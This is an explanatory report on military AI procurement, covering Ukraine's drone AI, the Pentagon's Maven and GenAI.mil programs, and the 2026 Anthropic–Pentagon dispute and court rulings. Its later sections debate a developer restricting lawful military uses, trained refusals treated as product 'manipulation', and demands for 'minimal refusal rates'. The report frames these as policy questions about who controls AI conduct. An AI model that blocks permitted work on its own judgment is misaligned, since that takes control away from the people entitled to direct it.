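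Bego argues that AI companies in smaller countries often fail to grow because they lack capital and skilled staff, and that promising ones move to the United States. Higher military spending could give these companies a dependable customer at home. That would attract investors and engineers, and other local firms could hire from the same pool and borrow ideas. Because AI has many uses, the companies might later sell some of their work to civilian buyers. Wartime experience is a further advantage that is difficult to buy.

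Israel is one of Bego's examples. It ranks seventh in the world in AI by one index, although its economy ranks 29th and its population 97th. Many of its technology workers served in the armed forces. South Korea has brought its large corporations into arms production and become an important exporter. These cases are consistent with the argument but do not prove it, because both countries also had strong universities and civilian technology firms. Bego calls the paper's conclusions "inevitably speculative".

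The argument is more convincing for applied AI, such as drone vision, than for frontier models. Bego divides the AI race into three contests: to build the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. A defense ministry's orders can support a company that adapts an existing vision model to a drone. In a country of Ukraine's size, they will not cover the cost of the compute needed for a frontier model, and Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that Ukraine cannot build one. Even in drones, some of the growth may happen abroad. One person in the industry told the Kyiv Independent that it was much easier to attract investment in Britain than in Ukraine.

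### Narrow data and Chinese parts

Combat footage may do little for commercial AI in general. Developers quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* complained that the footage was uneven in quality and said that labeling and cleaning it was the expensive part. Models also need separate training for each task. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that spotting a Shahed at long range differs from tracking a quadcopter at 200 meters, and that thermal images at night differ from ordinary video by day. If training on one kind of drone helps little with another, footage of either is unlikely to make a chatbot better at law or programming.

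Battlefield data could still improve the military versions of general models. Steckler and Winter-Levy observe that armed forces increasingly use large language models to rank targets and support decisions, although these models were trained mostly on data from the open internet and on little combat data. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Britain is considering using the Avengers data for decision support as well as target identification. Better synthetic data may eventually reduce the demand for real footage, but for now the war supplies footage that developers cannot get commercially.

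Hardware is a more immediate problem. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* mentions that the Ukrainian ministry had contracted for twice as many Mavic, Autel and Matrice drones as before, all of which come from companies based in Shenzhen, China. Ukrainian manufacturers also rely on Chinese components for their own drones. They have used 3D printing to reduce that dependence, but a printer can make a frame much more easily than a motor, a battery or a camera sensor.

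Ukraine's military orders therefore bring business to commercial industry in China, which the United States regards as its main rival. Ukraine probably depends more on DJI's products than DJI, which sells drones worldwide, depends on Ukraine's orders. China has restricted exports of some drones and parts since 2023, and tighter limits could delay Ukrainian production no matter how good the software becomes. Britain and Ukraine plan to explore low-power AI chips for future drones, but these chips would replace at most one of the imported parts.

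## How the US military buys commercial AI, 2012 to 2026

The US military buys much of its AI from commercial companies, but contracts, security checks and separate government networks delay its arrival. Ukrainian soldiers, by contrast, could buy a camera drone in a shop and fly it at the front a few days later.

### From video games to drone footage

A video game has to work out the color of millions of points on a screen dozens of times a second. Graphics chips do this by doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Gamers bought these chips in large numbers from the late 1990s, and those sales paid for faster ones. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's AI, need much the same arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. The military had a small part in this through DARPA, which helped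 fund Brook, an earlier Stanford University project with a similar aim. Brook's lead developer, Ian Buck, went on to create CUDA at Nvidia.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. Programs in the contest had five guesses at what each photograph showed. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Technology companies soon adopted the method for their products.

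American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, a pilot program with Palantir, Google and other companies. Its first task was to build computer vision models that could pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

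Maven's chips and basic method came from the commercial market, but the footage and the list of things to look for were military. Ordinary photographs show few trucks from above, so engineers had to train models on labeled drone images, as Ukraine's developers did later. Google withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested, and other contractors continued the work.

### Maven becomes a command system

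Maven's sources now include cell phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors as well as video, according to Toh and Ayoub. The project produced the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from these sources on a digital map and gives users AI tools to analyze it. The Army has used the system to follow a battle and choose potential targets. The military has also used technology from Maven to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

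The Pentagon wants the software to support command and control, the process commanders use to direct their forces. Toh and Ayoub compare the plan to Uber, which combines data about drivers and riders to match them. A military version would combine reports from many sensors and help a commander decide which unit should act on them. By March 2026 all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, were using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

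That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, more than nine years after Maven began. A program of record is a long-term program with its own place in the defense budget. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), Feinberg said the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing". The department plans to raise spending on the system to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to a Pentagon official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026).

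### The July 2025 contracts

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the Defense Department became interested in large language models, which can write and summarize text and produce computer code. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The office called this a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO, 2025).

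The firms were to develop AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with less supervision than a chatbot needs. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* says the agents would read classified data, reason about it and make recommendations inside existing military software, including the Maven Smart System. The two-year contracts were Other Transaction Agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Some staff could already use commercial models through the department's data platforms, so the new money was mainly for adapting the technology to military work.

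These were small contracts for the firms. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million comes to $25 million a quarter, about 0.25 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The $200 million is also a ceiling, and the department did not commit to spending all of it. In 1962, by contrast, the government bought every integrated circuit the industry shipped. The department also spends far more on other commercial technology. In 2022 it awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

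### What the firms agreed to do

The announcement gave little detail, but The Intercept, a news organization, later sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract records. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the firms agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Later versions of the contracts added products, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

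All four contracts provided for the department and the firms to share information. The department could give the firms test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The firms would report how well their models performed, predict how the technology would develop and comment on the department's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would also join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI.

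The military briefings were partly meant to "inform development / release of technologies". A company that learns about a foreign threat might therefore change what it builds or release a product sooner. In that way, rivalry between states could directly drive the race between companies. The records show that the firms could receive such briefings, but not that any briefing changed a commercial product.

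Under an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help personnel install and use its models. These engineers can work at combatant commands, where they can see how the models fail and tell OpenAI. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. OpenAI says that its tools support legitimate national security work, and that its contract prohibits using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

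The amendment also has a section on overseeing the system, but the government withheld all of it. The records released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

The same lawsuit started a dispute over how often a military model may refuse a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft from the department and that it rejected the wording before signing. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then retracted this. The department says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The signed amendment has a section under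 the same heading, on testing and refining these models, but the government withheld its text. Even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse, so it was trying to specify how the product behaved as well as buy what was on the market.

### GenAI.mil and the 2026 strategy

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with a version of Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes Hegseth telling the whole workforce to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Before the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly models built in military laboratories. GenAI.mil passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

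By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had tried GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, estimated that about 500,000, or one in six of all personnel, used generative AI almost every day. His estimate is the better measure of adoption, because the larger figure would include anyone who used the tool just once to obey Hegseth's order.

The AI acceleration strategy followed in January. It was the department's third AI strategy in four years, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Hegseth built it around seven projects, each under a single leader who had to show results within six months and report progress monthly.

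| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways to fight with AI, and against it |
| Agent Network | Develop agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons faster |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more responsive, with results that officials can interpret |
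| GenAI.mil | Give all personnel access to leading models |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop agents for administrative work |

The strategy also gives even reluctant officials reasons to use AI. Funding decisions depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps them, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive the department's own rules, but not requirements set by law.

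### Why the Pentagon wants several vendors

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026. An official quoted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) said the Pentagon wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", in which a customer finds it too difficult to change suppliers. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but dropped it after disagreeing with the company over military uses.

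Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks before its rivals because Anthropic had integrated it with Palantir's software, which was already approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind, troops would have been stuck with it. Michael told reporters that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week — who’s leading and what", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

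In May 2026 the department reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon (DefenseScoop, 2026). Michael said that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. He also said that people who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was not neutral, since the department was fighting Anthropic in court. Still, different models may suit different tasks. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text.

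Putting several vendors on one platform makes them compete for users inside the department, as they do in the commercial market. Users can change models without waiting for a new contract, so a company that falls behind may lose them. Hegseth also wants systems whose parts other suppliers can replace without the main contractor's help. The threat of replacement gives vendors a reason to deliver updates quickly, though they already had a stronger one because their commercial customers can also switch. The department has excluded Anthropic, however, so it cannot use the leading model when that model is Anthropic's.

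### How long a new model takes to arrive

The lag between a model's public release and its military use varies, because bringing in a new supplier takes much more preparation than adopting a new version of an approved model.

| Product | Starting point | Government access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as a product | Public launch, November 2022 | GenAI.mil, August 31, 2026 | 45 months |
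| Gemini, as a product | Public launch, December 2023 | GenAI.mil, December 9, 2025 | 24 months |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | Agreement, about December 2025 | GenAI.mil, August 31, 2026 | Over 8 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement, February 9, 2026 | GenAI.mil, August 31, 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model | Public release, March 2026 | Federal cloud services, June 2026 | About 3 months |

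The first two rows overstate the delay for current technology, since companies had replaced the original models many times before GenAI.mil opened. A government version of ChatGPT had also been available to federal agencies since at least January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. The article reports the June release of GPT-5.4 as well. The two rows that begin with an agreement or announcement measure preparation time and do not show how old the model was when it arrived. GPT-5.4 comes closest to showing the lag between release and access, but federal access does not mean that military staff could use it that day.

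The military therefore probably takes about three months to adopt a new version of a familiar model, and seven to nine months to bring a new supplier onto a military platform. If a developer releases a major model every three months, a three-month delay leaves the military one release behind, and an eight-month delay leaves it two behind. Both delays exceed Hegseth's 30-day standard, but they are short compared with the lag in the 1980 weapons whose chips were at least ten years out of date.

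ChatGPT's preparation took most of 2026. OpenAI announced the plan in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and in June it still expected to be ready in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). It was nearly two months late, and that delay alone was longer than Hegseth's 30 days. A former official described the work to Nextgov. Staff have to find enough compute, track users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will need and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, builds a separate environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

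Approval for classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now takes less than three months, according to industry participants in a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. They date the change to the dispute with Anthropic, after which the department needed replacements quickly.

### Access is not the same as use

Even a current model may not help staff much if they cannot connect it to their work. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, build agents with it or use it inside an email inbox.

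This is one person's estimate, and it does not separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. The official's experience may not be typical, since another official told Harper that staff had already used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents. But a newer model would not supply the missing connections to email and other software.

Michael has made a similar argument about the whole department, saying it "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Defense Science Board warned of slow implementation in 1982 when it reviewed plans for faster military chips. In both cases the technology existed before the department was ready to use it. When adoption is the bottleneck, a faster commercial race adds less to military power than the release dates suggest, because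 the military can't use much of each improvement until staff have the necessary software, data and training.

Compute is another constraint. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that neither the department nor the industry had enough compute for the AI that people were adding to everything. Stanley wanted staff to choose models no larger than their tasks required. While compute is scarce, more military use can take capacity from commercial customers. Over time, it may also encourage suppliers to build more, but the military is a small part of the demand for compute.

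### Speed and testing

Hegseth argues that the military should adopt AI quickly because rivals are adopting it too and an armed force learns what works by using it. The strategy calls for experiments in the field, feedback within days and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, peacetime officials tend to overlook that troops go without useful tools during long reviews. The department says GenAI.mil has cut "many tasks from months to days", according to DW, and military leaders say Maven has made finding and striking targets much faster.

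Toh and Ayoub answer that many claims about military AI remain untested. They criticize the Pentagon for sharply cutting its central work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians while it speeds up adoption. A model may mistake civilians for targets or miss a real threat, and the person meant to check its recommendations may come to trust them too readily. Because vendors treat much of their technology as proprietary, the Pentagon may lack the data to find such faults.

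Military technology from commercial companies has not always worked. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract of about $480 million for prototype augmented reality headsets, and in 2021 it added a production contract worth up to about $22 billion. Toh and Ayoub report that the work produced no effective prototype, and that the Army later transferred the production contract to Anduril. Drones that American startups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors and were easy to jam. Field trials mostly reveal common failures like these, and a mistake that occurs once in several thousand targets may not appear until it kills someone. Supporters of speed could still argue that the trials exposed the drones' faults, which is how Hegseth wants the process to work.

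The Brennan Center also objects that vendors help make the policies they profit from. Toh and Ayoub write that industry leaders have a growing role in decisions about buying, testing and overseeing military AI. In the 2025 contracts, for example, the four firms agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. According to the contracts, AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the department avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this arrangement was a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessments.

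The Pentagon needs the companies' knowledge, because outsiders know little about models that are still in development. It could ask for their forecasts and still pay someone else to test the finished product. Hegseth's 30-day goal applies both to AI that drafts letters and to AI that proposes targets, but the amount of testing should depend on the task. A clerk can correct a badly drafted letter before sending it, so a month's delay may do more harm than the occasional error. An officer who has a few minutes to check a proposed target has less chance of catching a mistake, and nobody can reverse the strike.

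## When a firm limits military use: Google in 2018, Anthropic in 2026

A company that doubts whether its AI suits a military task can turn the work down or write a limit into the contract. Google gave up its part of Project Maven in 2018. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its contract terms, and the Defense Department declared the company a risk to national security.

### Google leaves Maven

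In March 2018 news reports revealed that Google was supplying Maven with software that recognized objects in drone video. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and had non-offensive uses. Many employees thought that helping the military find people and vehicles would help it kill people. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project because Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

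Managers told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails that reporters obtained gave its value as $15 million, with possible growth to $250 million a year. Even $250 million would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The staff had more leverage than the customer did, because rivals were competing to hire AI researchers and Google could not easily replace those who left.

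On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles that said Google would not build, among other things, weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. He added that Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October the company also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

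The weapons pledge applied to technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help injure them. It might not have ruled out Maven, since software that picks out trucks in a video has many other uses. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defense secretary, thought the protesters had considered only one kind of harm. He argued that better analysis of drone footage might also save American soldiers or civilians from an attack, and pointed out that Google had recently opened an AI research center in China.

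Google's principles kept the company out of some military business for several years, but the military still got the technology from other companies. Palantir took over a central part of Maven, and Microsoft and Amazon won related contracts.

In February 2025 Google deleted the list of things it would not build from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but did not mention weapons. Ten months later its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

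Hassabis and Manyika cited state rivalry as a reason to relax Google's safety limit. It may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to American defense agencies later that year, so Google's pledge had begun to put the company at a disadvantage. Google's staff had also lost some leverage. In April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

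### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic did not object to most military work. Its terms let defense customers use its model, Claude, to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. The Defense Department began using Claude under those restrictions in 2024 and later gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

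In the fall of 2025 the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for a term allowing its use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where an error could kill American troops or civilians.

Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. For example, an agency can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers. Analysts could do little with such records for millions of people, but an AI model could combine them with other data into a profile of each person. A limit on autonomous weapons might become unnecessary as models grow more reliable, but better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

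On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he wanted the company to accept the term by 5 p.m. on February 27 or he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions through the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

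The next afternoon Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

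### Two designations and two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of the supplier's products in defense work. Congress wrote both laws to address sabotage and espionage. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) notes that the Senate report on the 2018 law discussed a Russian software company and two Chinese telecommunications equipment makers. As far as Anthropic knew, the government had publicly used that law only once before, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia.

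| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
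| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set it aside on August 27, 2026 | The judges upheld it 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. Lin did not require the department to keep using Claude. On April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to decide the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

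Lin's final ruling in August was mostly about speech. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, which the Constitution forbids. Hegseth's announcement had accused Anthropic of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole justification, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

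The department answered that it would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk. Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it. Michael's friendly email after the designation was further evidence against the department's claim.

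In September, the D.C. Circuit reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Section 4713 also did not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulated a product to deny its function by making Claude refuse certain tasks. The lack of advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth rejected its arguments on June 3.

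Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had said, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She thought words such as "sabotage" showed what kind of manipulation Congress meant, and that this did not include a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked.

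The two rulings do not contradict each other on the law, since one statute concerns adversaries and the other concerns any person. The department itself had described the designations as distinct actions with different scopes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges disagreed about why officials acted. Lin concluded that officials were punishing criticism, while Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao concluded that they were responding to a rejected contract term.

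On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the records of Congress's discussions suggest a narrower law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

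### Who should decide

Trump and Hegseth made a serious argument, though they mixed it with insults. Voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws. Nobody elected Anthropic, yet a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a say in how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize officials and decline their business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" once the military depends on it.

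The department also had practical worries. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the software would keep working.

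Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation. The company also denied that it could interfere with military operations. After the department installs a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. Its lawyers argued that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly instead of refusing in public. Anthropic had never disputed the department's right to end the contract and buy from someone else.

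Katsas responded to the point about access by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the fear of a hidden switch, because a military that wants each new model within weeks also gets any refusals the developer has trained into it. The department tests every version before use, but tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

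But the same is true of any vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Katsas could reply that Anthropic was unusually open about training its values into Claude, and that its restrictions had blocked some government requests. In the incident Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

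The argument for elected control is also weaker where little law applies. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directives. Anthropic's limit would have survived such a change, which may be why both sides cared about it so much. Supporters of the department would say Congress should fill gaps in the law, and a company's contract is a poor substitute. Anthropic's supporters can answer that Congress has not filled them, and that a developer knows better than legislators what its model gets wrong.

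Neither side's account makes the limits sound very powerful. Anthropic could not observe how the department used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or a contractor. Contractual limits like these work mainly because officials and their lawyers try to comply with what they have signed. The limits could still have prevented a program that officials would have had to approve in writing, such as one for autonomous strikes.

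### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a message to his staff that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The restrictions that OpenAI describes in its contract sound like Anthropic's two limits, but their effect depends heavily on the wording. A clause that forbids only what the law already forbids is compatible with a term allowing all lawful purposes, and it places no new limit on the department. Anthropic wanted clauses that restricted the department more than the law does.

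Hegseth's January strategy required the term in every AI contract, so the firms that reached classified agreements in May presumably accepted it in some form. In February, Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI denies signing a contract that included the phrase "minimal refusal rates." The Intercept found the phrase in a version labeled P00003, and a separate document shows that both parties signed a version with that label on February 6. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing on the pages it received marked them as drafts. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that there had been some confusion between the released files and the signed contract.

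The signature page is not conclusive, because the two sides could have used the label P00003 for both a draft and the final text. It is also plausible that someone made a mistake when releasing the files. Either way, the department had sought the clause by early February, about three weeks before its deadline for Anthropic.

A low refusal rate can be legitimate. Intelligence analysts have to read about bombs and poisons, and a model that keeps refusing to discuss them is useless for that work. Anthropic had trained its own government version, Claude Gov, to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse. But if a vendor removes most refusals, its restrictions on use depend almost entirely on the contract, and the department was trying to remove the contract's restrictions too.

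### What a refusal costs the buyer

A vendor's bargaining power depends on how much the buyer would lose if the vendor left:

cost of losing the vendor = quality gap to the next vendor + cost of switching

The buyer should accept a limit only if it costs less than this. Suppose that a limit costs the department $70 million, counting both the uses it gives up and the uncertainty, and that using a weaker model costs $10 million for every month the model trails the best one. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

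| The next vendor | Quality gap ($ million) | Cost of switching ($ million) | Cost of losing the vendor ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months behind, not yet installed | 80 | 40 | 120 | Accept the limit |
| Two months behind, not yet installed | 20 | 40 | 60 | Switch |
| Two months behind, already installed | 20 | 5 | 25 | Switch |

The limit costs the same in every row. In the second row, the vendor has lost its bargaining power only because a rival has improved its model, perhaps to win banks and software companies as customers. Commercial competition can therefore undo a military safety limit even if no firm intended it. The department has also installed several vendors' models in advance on GenAI.mil, which further weakens the position of a vendor that refuses.

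The department's choice would be different if every capable vendor insisted on the same limit, because it could then avoid the limit only by giving up frontier models altogether. If those models were worth $500 million to the department, it would do better to accept a limit that cost it $70 million. The example also suggests why the department might reject a limit it could afford. If it gives way to one vendor, others may ask for limits of their own, and the department has to count those costs too.

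Google's withdrawal fits the example well. In 2018 Maven was a young project, several companies could recognize objects in video, and Google gave nine months' notice. The department had no reason to change the project to keep one supplier and did not change it. Google was not really bargaining, though, because most of the protesters wanted the company out of military work and no concession by the department would have satisfied them.

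Anthropic seemed to be in a much better position. The Pentagon had relied on Claude alone, and contractors had built it into their software. Yet in September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. Officials had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September, so the migration was running only slightly late. The half-year of work was a real burden, but one the department could bear. Michael's figure doesn't measure how well the new models do the work, though.

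The government also returned to Anthropic where the company's models were much better than its rivals'. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered government agencies access. Lin's ruling cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. This was less than two months after Trump wrote that the government did not need or want Anthropic's technology.

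A buyer normally either accepts a vendor's limit or finds another supplier. A government can also make refusal more expensive for the vendor, which Hegseth did and the example leaves out. Anthropic's cancelled agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Most of that money would have come from other agencies and from companies that also sell to the military. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it ever disagreed with the Secretary.

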